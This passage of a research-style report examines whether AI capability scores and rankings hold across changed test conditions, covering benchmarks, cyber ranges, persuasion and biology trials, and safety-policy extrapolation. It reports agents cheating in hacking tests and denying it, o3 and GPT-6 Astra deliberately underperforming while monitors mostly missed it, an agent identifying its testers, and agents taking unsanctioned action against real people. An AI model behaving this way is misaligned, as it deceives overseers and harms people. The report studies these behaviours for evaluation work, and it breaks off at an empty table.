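| Llama2-70b-chat | 61.1 | 41.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 | 44.6 |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
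| Kendall's correlation with normal ranking (all 11 models) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

(The paper describes a rescaled correlation that runs from 0 to 1, but the published scores show that these are ordinary Kendall correlations.)

Llama2-7b came last of the 11 models on the normal test and first when the correct answer was always A. It rose because it tends to choose A, which also lowers its score when A is always wrong. Averaging the four altered tests cancels out most of the models' position preferences, and the resulting ranking differs from the normal one by only one swapped pair. The changes in ranking therefore come mainly from tests that favour one position, and a test that spreads its correct answers evenly across positions largely avoids them.

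Shuffling the answers also reordered the models, with a Kendall correlation of 0.56 between the two rankings. But the researchers did this for only three subjects, about 300 questions in all, so each score has a typical error of nearly 3 percentage points. Several models' scores were closer together than that, so chance probably explains some of the swaps. Chance is less likely to explain the largest change, in which Yi-6b lost 8 points and fell from third place to ninth.

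The ranking also depended on the scoring method. The usual method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Another shows the model each answer separately, without the alternatives, and compares the probabilities it assigns to the answers themselves. Yi-6b dropped several places under the second method, and also when unusual symbols replaced the letters. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the standard format, but they couldn't check because its training data is secret. Minor rewording of the instructions hardly affected the ranking.

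Prompts can matter more for weak models. When Tang told two general-purpose models how many moves it would take to force checkmate, one model's rate of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20%, while the other's fell from 19.3% to 3.1%. The hint reversed their ranking, although neither was good at the puzzles.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If some models have had more training on a test's format or subject than others, their ranking partly measures that training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that this could explain why one family of models seems better than another. They proposed fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same relevant examples before the test.

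Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 tests in subjects such as language, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each test, using examples that came with the test but weren't among its questions. Each time, they tried three settings and kept the one that worked best on another set of examples. This gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

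They then ranked the models on each test and compared the rankings for every pair of tests. Without the preparation, Kendall's correlation averaged 0.52, so two tests ranked a pair of models in opposite orders roughly 24% of the time. With it, the average was 0.76, or opposite orders about 12% of the time. The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Even between the two mathematics tests, it was only 0.55 without the preparation, and it rose to 0.84 with it.

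In the shared-skill model, practice for one test counts as skill specific to that test. If scores follow bell curves, Kendall correlations of 0.52 and 0.76 correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93. Specific skill and noise would then account for about 27% of the variation in scores before the extra training and about 7% after.

Fine-tuning might create the agreement instead of revealing it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models (those not trained to follow instructions), the ranking on this task before fine-tuning had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the test rankings afterward. Fine-tuning can't have created the earlier ranking, so both rankings probably reflect a real difference between the models. For models already trained to follow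 instructions, the correlation was only 0.51.

Much of the agreement may reflect differences in model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and those trained with more computing power generally did better after fine-tuning. Rankings of similar-sized models would probably agree less. The method also requires suitable training examples and permission to fine-tune the models, which some companies don't readily give. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for examples by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics tests.

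### Why these findings are compatible

Differences in the models' preparation may explain why the image results and the leaderboard results seem to conflict. Most of the image classifiers were trained on the same pictures, so they were about equally prepared for a new test. The language models were trained on different text, and some were better prepared for the multiple-choice format than others. The wildlife camera results fit this explanation, since classifiers with earlier ImageNet training followed a different line from those without it.

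Unequal preparation can't explain all of these results. The tissue classifiers all trained for the same task, but some evidently learned cues that didn't work at the new hospital.

None of these studies tested whether equal preparation would stop a ranking from changing when the answers change position. It probably would help, because fine-tuning on examples with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters should make a model less likely to favour one letter. But neither study settles this, because Zhang and colleagues compared different tests, while Alzahrani and colleagues altered a single one.

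The two kinds of ranking are also useful to different people. Someone who will use a model as it is needs to know how well it performs without extra training, including whether it does poorly on particular formats. If they will adapt the model first, they need to know how good it can become, which safety testers also try to find out through elicitation. A model could rank low for the first purpose and high for the second, and both rankings would be correct.

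## Dangerous-capability tests repeated under changed conditions

Retesting a dangerous capability under new conditions is expensive, and for some capabilities it would be reckless. But researchers have measured several dangerous capabilities in more than one setting, such as hacking with and without defenders, or persuasion in the open and in secret. Most of these comparisons cover only two or three models, so they are better evidence about how well models perform in each setting than about how they rank.

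### A network built to resist attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack, partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, its hardest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. The run counts below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

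| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11* | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*\*An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run*

Two perfect records can't show which model is better, because a model that really succeeds 78% of the time would still win 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty. But GPT-6.2 Astra took only about 40% of the other model's time and cost. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded on the task it failed if given different prompts, more time or more tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

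Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were off, and no security team was watching the network. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

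Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI thinks that better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results. The network's small size could have helped or hurt them, because it gave them less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this network, but their success rate could be lower against real companies, where a security team might notice and respond. AISI plans to separate two of the questions in the next version of the range by testing models both from outside the network and with a foothold already inside it.

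GPT-6 Astra also did at least as well as Sol in other hacking tests, but its lead varied widely. The table adds results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests attacks from start to finish.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
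| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | 100 |

The models ranked in the same order on these tests, apart from the tie at zero, but the gaps between them changed. The length of an attack may partly explain this. If an attack requires 30 successful steps, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps completes it 74% of the time, and one that succeeds at 90% completes it 4% of the time. Agents can retry failed steps, so real gaps should grow more slowly, but a modest difference in skill could still determine the outcome of almost every run of a long attack.

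Two models that perform equally well on one test can perform differently on another. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks but only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on a second kind of test.

### Adding defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same four networks with and without an AI defender to measure the defender's effect. The defender could strengthen the network's security, watch for intrusions and respond to them. On the two MHBench networks, the attacker succeeded by capturing flags (markers placed on the target machines), and on the other two by taking full control of computers.

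| Network | Without defender | With defender |
|---|---:|---:|
| MHBench, 6 computers | 100% of flags | 0% |
| MHBench, 30 computers | 100% of flags | 0% |
| Military intelligence | 16 computers | 0 |
| Enterprise | 11 computers | 6 |

This is a much larger change in level than most of the game variants produced, but the results may overstate how well the defenders did. The zeros on MHBench come from the most effective of three defensive strategies. Those runs lasted only an hour, so a defender could also have kept the attacker at zero just by slowing it down. On the military network, existing security measures were responsible for part of the result. Several of the researchers also work for the company that supplied the last two networks.

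In the study, a small model called alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, where the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did far better. As a defender there, it prevented as many captures as Opus did. But it failed as a defender on the enterprise network, where the attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender. Attack and defence evidently share some skills, but a ranking for one can be badly wrong for the other.

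Nobody has published results for the Astra models against active defenders on Zero Energy. The Astra models are stronger attackers than the one in this study, so the study's figures can't show how they would perform. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND recommends that hacking evaluations include active defenders, although this makes the evaluations much more complex and expensive.

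### Giving the same model a bigger budget

Most tests stop a model after it has used a fixed number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI varied that limit and estimated the length of the hacking tasks each model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. For the best models, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

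That sevenfold rise equals 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so the larger budget made as much difference as about 13 months of progress. Among models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

Changing the token budget can change the gaps between models' scores, and in principle their order. AISI reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. Its example is a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Suppose an older model scores 10% with 2 million tokens but gains only 3 points per doubling. The older model would score higher up to about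 8.5 million tokens and lower after that, reaching 24% at 50 million.

A low token limit can also hide a capability completely. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, so counting partial progress shows that it was much closer to Mythos Preview than complete successes alone would suggest.

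More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little without that feedback. Even in hacking and software, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

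The model can change between tests, as well as its budget. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. But the new version also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra also used a pre-release version, so the public may be using a slightly different model.

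### Faults that show up in the logs

A broken test can produce a wrong score. The best way to check for this is to read the logs, which record what the agent did at each step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs and collected further cases from other evaluators for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16% too low |
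| Overly strict grading in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17% too low |
| Missing tools | Adding them often raised scores by more than 10% |
| Errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a customer service test | Success in five out of five attempts was nearly 50% too low |
| Solutions available online or in a project's later code | Too high, by an unknown amount |

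Refusals can also lower a score. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found that models refused the task in some cases and had trouble using their tools in others. A test that counts a refusal as a failure measures willingness and ability together. Turning the safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy, makes ability easier to measure but doesn't show how the public version would respond.

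Agents raise their scores by cheating, which AISI defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task. Every model it checked tried this in hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had turned a failure into a pass, its score would have been about 14 percentage points too high. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but far too little to explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy.

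Asking the models whether they cheated is a poor way to detect cheating. AISI found that the models didn't reliably admit to it and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment, even if the tasks were identical. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the organisation running it and one of its human operators, and worked out when AISI had done some of its research.

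In an older review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, however, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, which includes knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. But their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, and they found this judgement the most sensitive to how strictly they scored the studies. The OpenClaw agent was also free to investigate its surroundings, which is different from answering questions about itself.

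Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes its behaviour, and there is some evidence that it can. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should get some wrong on purpose.

The stated purpose of a task can also affect performance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI compared matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research into making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed 16% of the graded items under the capability description but about 10% under the safety description. Its responses didn't disclose the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

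A change that affects one model but not another can reverse their ranking. A model that scored 13% under both descriptions would score higher than GPT-6 Astra on the safety tasks but lower on the others. GPT-6 Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it is unclear whether a hacking test would produce the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy suggests that any such effect there was too small to make it fail.

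### Open and covert persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is a study from AISI and Oxford in which AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These are strong results for open persuasion, where the purpose of the conversation is to change someone's mind.

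Covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Whenever a particular economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

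Secrecy may not be the main reason for the difference, because an open conversation can be about the policy from beginning to end, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise it. To isolate the effect of secrecy, an experiment would need to give both groups the same amount of argument about the same policy.

The comparison also shows only how much the AI's effect shrank, not whether AI still outranks human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues ranked AI above human experts in open persuasion, but nobody has tested how well those experts would do if they had to slip their arguments into eight weeks of ordinary conversation. Their effect might shrink just as much, in which case AI would still rank above them even though its own effect had almost vanished.

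### From biology questions to the laboratory

AI models have scored alarmingly high on some written biology tests. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

But a test like this measures the model's answers, and the worry is about what a person could do with them. A randomised trial measures that directly by comparing people who are given access to AI with people who aren't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 novices, who attempted a series of laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

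In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. When the tasks were pooled, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the chance of success.

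*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested work done entirely on a computer and found a very different result. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to the setting, because laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. But the studies also used different people and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. The laboratory trial's result may also not hold for current models, which are much stronger than the ones it used.

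How much AI helps may also depend on the user's skill. SecurityBrief US reported on a three-day hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the other teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. If AI caused those differences, it widened the gap between strong and weak teams. However, teams chose whether to use AI, and better-prepared teams may have been more likely to use it.

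### Software benchmarks and working developers

The best evidence on how benchmark scores compare with results at work comes from software, which isn't dangerous in itself. SWE-Bench gives models real problems from software projects and checks their solutions with automated tests. According to research that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the people who maintain those projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass. A model whose solutions pass 80% of the time might therefore produce acceptable work only 40% of the time.

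METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how AI affects developers' speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

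The contrast with the high benchmark scores doesn't necessarily mean the scores were inaccurate. The developers already knew the code, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. They also had to meet their projects' standards, which automated tests don't fully check.

A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 gave a different result. Developers who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

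METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, leaving them out made it look less useful than it was. In freestyle chess, by contrast, selection can make ratings look more transferable than they are.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in trials of this kind, people in the control group may use AI anyway, and developers may update the model partway through. It recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one particular combination of model, task and users.

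### Which way the tests err

Tests of what a model can do at its best underestimate it more often than they overestimate it. More tokens, better tools and repaired grading nearly always raised scores or left them unchanged. This is expected because a model can fail for many reasons unrelated to skill, but it is unlikely to complete a 20-hour attack by luck. The main exception is cheating, which inflates scores, though reviewers can often catch it by reading the logs.

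When researchers measured effects on people or defended systems, the results usually suggested that the simpler test had overestimated what AI could achieve. Each of those settings added an obstacle that the simpler test had left out, such as a defender or hands-on laboratory work. This pattern rests on only a handful of cases, and the developer trials show how quickly newer models can change the result. Researchers also chose which obstacles to add, and they have had less reason to test settings that would make an attack easier, such as a company with outdated software and nobody watching its network.

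Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control over AI, and found none whose results clearly generalised beyond the experiment. They suspect that the gap between tests and deployment may cause people to underestimate real-world risk, and argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test for the most dangerous properties. Even ordinary tests can have real effects. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

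There is too little evidence to say how often changing the test conditions changes how models rank. GPT-6 Astra never fell behind GPT-5.6 Sol in the hacking tests, but those two are far apart in skill, and large leads rarely reverse. The persuasion and laboratory studies didn't rank the same set of models in both settings.

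## Extrapolating from a capability test to a different deployment

Developers test a model in one setting, compare its score with a threshold, and assume that the result holds where people will use the model, though the conditions are rarely exactly the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies rely on capability thresholds, so it matters a lot whether this assumption is correct.

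### The argument and its missing premise

The reasoning usually has this form:

1. In the test, the model scored below the danger threshold.
2. The deployment is similar to the test.
3. Therefore, the model is below the threshold in the deployment.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, contains a version of this argument. A company using it would consider a model safe to deploy, in terms of catastrophic risk, if the model meets several conditions. One is that it scores substantially lower than human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on some cheap benchmarks.

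The conclusion follows from the two premises only if moving from the test to the deployment changes the score by less than the model's distance from the threshold. Two settings can look similar without meeting this condition. Most agents failed at the altered Pong, although it looked almost the same as the original, and a larger token budget, which may seem like a technical detail, let the best models complete much longer hacking tasks.

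The first premise can be weak too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a test. The test must be large enough, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and a good result must reflect a real property of the model, not just learning to pass the test. Even the first condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. Suppose a model produces harmful output for either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and both rates seem equally likely before testing. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, there is still about a 43% chance that the model has the higher rate. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would reduce that chance to about 7%.

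Evidence that models rank in the same order in a test and in deployment doesn't show that a model below a threshold in the test will stay below it in deployment, because the threshold applies to the model's score. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% in a test, the threshold is 50%, and every model scores 25 points higher in deployment. The order and the gaps don't change, but the best model scores 55%, which is above the threshold.

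### Splitting a score into parts

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for estimating how far scores from one set of conditions hold in others. It splits each score into five parts:

score = overall average + model + setting + model-by-setting + error

Suppose models average 45% across all settings. One model is 5 points worse than average, and it takes a test that is 15 points harder than average. The test suits this model, which adds 3 points, and luck adds another 2. Its score is 45 − 5 − 15 + 3 + 2, or 30%.

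The setting term shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it changes the level of the scores but not their order. The model-by-setting term, or interaction, shifts some models' scores more than others. This can change the order, or only the gaps between models, as when one model pulls further ahead on a harder test. The shared-skill model has no setting term because it only compares players with one another.

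*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, makes the same distinction. Relative error changes the order of the scores, and absolute error also includes shifts that affect all of them. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives formulas for scores averaged over several conditions. For models tested in n settings, ignoring luck, they reduce to

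relative error variance = V(model-by-setting) / n

absolute error variance = (V(setting) + V(model-by-setting)) / n

The reliability is V(model) divided by the sum of V(model) and one of these errors. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the model term, 10 for the setting term and 8 for the interaction. With one test setting, the reliability is 400/464, or 0.86, for ranking the models, but only 400/564, or 0.71, for judging their level. Repeating the same test removes luck but doesn't improve either figure, because even a hundred consistent runs on one simulated network are evidence about only that network.

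In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied this theory to six models and four safety benchmarks. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work). Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 percentage points, and the third lowered it by 7.3.

Some individual models showed much larger effects than the averages. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Under the third scaffold, which splits a task into smaller ones, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on this benchmark and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The scaffold removed the multiple-choice options from most of the smaller tasks, so it changed the format of the questions as well as the way the models worked. These benchmarks measure properties such as bias and truthfulness, so the interactions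 between model and scaffold could be larger or smaller for dangerous capabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50%, and a model scores 30% in the only setting tested. Assume that luck plays no part, and that the setting and interaction effects have the invented standard deviations of 10 and 8 points. Each setting contributes a variance of 10² + 8², or 164, so the difference between the model's scores in two settings has a variance of 328 and a standard deviation of 18.1 points. The threshold is 20 points above the model's score, or 1.10 standard deviations, so the model has about a 13% chance of exceeding it in another setting.

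If 30% is instead the model's average over five settings, the variance is 164 for the deployment plus 164/5 for the uncertainty about the average. The standard deviation falls to 14.0 points and the chance to about 8%. Testing in more settings could reduce the chance only to 6%, because the deployment is a single setting and may be unusually favourable to the model.

Now suppose the interaction is zero, so models keep the same order and the same score gaps in every setting. After one test, the chance of the model passing the threshold in another setting is still 8%, because the setting term alone can raise its score by 20 points.

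Testers can estimate the setting term by running several older models in both settings, but not by repeating the original test. If the older models average the same score in both, only the interaction remains uncertain, and the new model's chance of scoring above 50% falls from 13% to about 4%. If they average 10 points higher in the deployment setting, the chance rises to about 19%.

All these figures depend on the assumptions that the scores follow bell curves, that testers know the spreads, and that they know nothing else about the model's ability. The bell curve fits poorly near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move in one direction. The figures also depend on the deployment being a random draw from the same range of settings as the tests. If none of the tests gave the model internet access and the deployment does, averaging more such tests won't correct for that difference.

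The spreads are hard to estimate because different organisations rarely publish results for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark came from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some of those differences may come from luck or mistakes, but they show that a score can depend a lot on who runs the test.

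### When a misuser can choose the setting

A misuser can try different prompts, tools and budgets and keep whatever works best. The table shows, for the same spreads, the chance that the model passes 50% in at least one of the settings tried.

| Result of the tests | One setting | Five settings | Ten settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% in one setting | 13% | 37% | 49% |
| Average of 30% over five settings | 8% | 30% | 47% |
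| True average known to be 30% | 6% | 26% | 46% |

A misuser who can choose from ten settings has nearly a 50% chance of success, even if testers know the model's average performance precisely. The best setting a misuser could find matters more than the average, so testers have to look for that setting. KataGo's rating similarly did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

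The table probably overstates the danger from small changes, because ten versions of the same prompt would give similar results and so count as fewer than ten settings. A misuser may also have less skill and money than the testers, and may face safeguards that the testers had turned off. But a popular model has many users, and once one finds a setting that works, others can copy it.

Some capability thresholds are already defined by what a model can do in favourable settings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A low score with the wrong tools would therefore not show that a model is below this threshold.

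### Does general ability make extrapolation safe?

Games may exaggerate how much a change of setting matters. They reward narrow specialisation, and a program trained only on Go can't do anything else. But language models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at law and programming. If their scores depend mostly on one general ability, a model that does badly on a hacking test probably couldn't do much better in a similar deployment.

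There is good evidence for such a general factor. If all pairs of tests in Zhang and colleagues' study were equally correlated, a single factor would account for about 74% of the variation in the models' scores, and 93% after every model received the same preparation. Gringras also cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability.

This is a good reason to expect smaller interactions among language models than among specialised game programs. But correlations don't depend on average scores, so even a perfect general factor wouldn't help estimate the setting term. The factor describes how models compare with one another, not how much a larger budget will help all of them or how much an active defender will hold them back.

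General ability also predicts less when the models are similar. Zhang and colleagues' models varied greatly in size, and a factor that separates small models from large ones may not separate the leading models from each other. Specialized training can matter more than general ability, as when the tiny KinGPT beat much larger models at chess puzzles. If a developer or malicious user trains a model specifically for hacking, its general scores could be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

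The general factor is still useful for extrapolation. If interactions are small, a change in setting affects most models about equally, so older models' results are a good guide to how much a new model's score will change.

### How rules treat similar models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies do less testing for some models that resemble ones already assessed. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act, which is enforceable from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

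Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three main conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific dangerous capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
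- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company doesn't need to have independent evaluators test it for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly updates to its report. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gave the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

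Comparing a new model with a reference model in the same setting is more reliable than extrapolating from a test to a deployment, because the setting term cancels out. If people have already used the reference model widely without serious harm, that record is also evidence about the absolute level of risk. But the comparison assumes that the models keep the same order across settings. With an interaction spread of 8 points, two models that scored the same on one benchmark would differ in another setting by a random amount with a standard deviation of 16 points. The new model would then have about an 11% chance of scoring more than 20 points above the reference model.

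For models from the same family, the real chance is probably much lower. Stockfish's levels kept their order in freestyle chess because they were versions of one program, and a small model trained like a larger one should have similar strengths and weaknesses. The exemption is harder to justify for a model trained on different data or for a different purpose, since light benchmarks may miss what it does best.

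The reference model may also not have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The assessment is normally required, but a model released before the Code's publication can qualify without it if the company understands the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### What companies must do when the setting changes

The Code also requires a company to update its report if new tools, more computing power or a new use materially undermines its case that the model is safe. The company's tests must match both the expected use of the model and the elicitation skills of likely misusers. It must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The Code does not specify the size of this margin, and the company makes the first judgment on whether a change is material.

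OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies most of these rules. The company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. It did this with Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them, so waiting for proof would have delayed the response by more than three weeks.

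The framework is also the one OpenAI must publish under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That law requires a report when a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It sets no numerical threshold for "substantially" and lets the developer explain in its framework what counts. A new use for an unchanged model could therefore fall outside the reporting rule. OpenAI promises to update its report if a new use or integration materially increases the risk, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act.

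Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This rule, too, depends more on the model than on how it is deployed, so if Anthropic gave an existing model powerful new tools, the public analysis might not appear until the next regular report.

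Earlier versions of the policy had a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that a model would stay below a threshold even if its scale increased sixfold. Such a margin is of little use unless tests can show whether a model is within it. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. In February 2026 the company added that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

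### What would make the extrapolation safer

Testers and developers have several ways to reduce the risk of a wrong extrapolation. They differ in cost and in which errors they address.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
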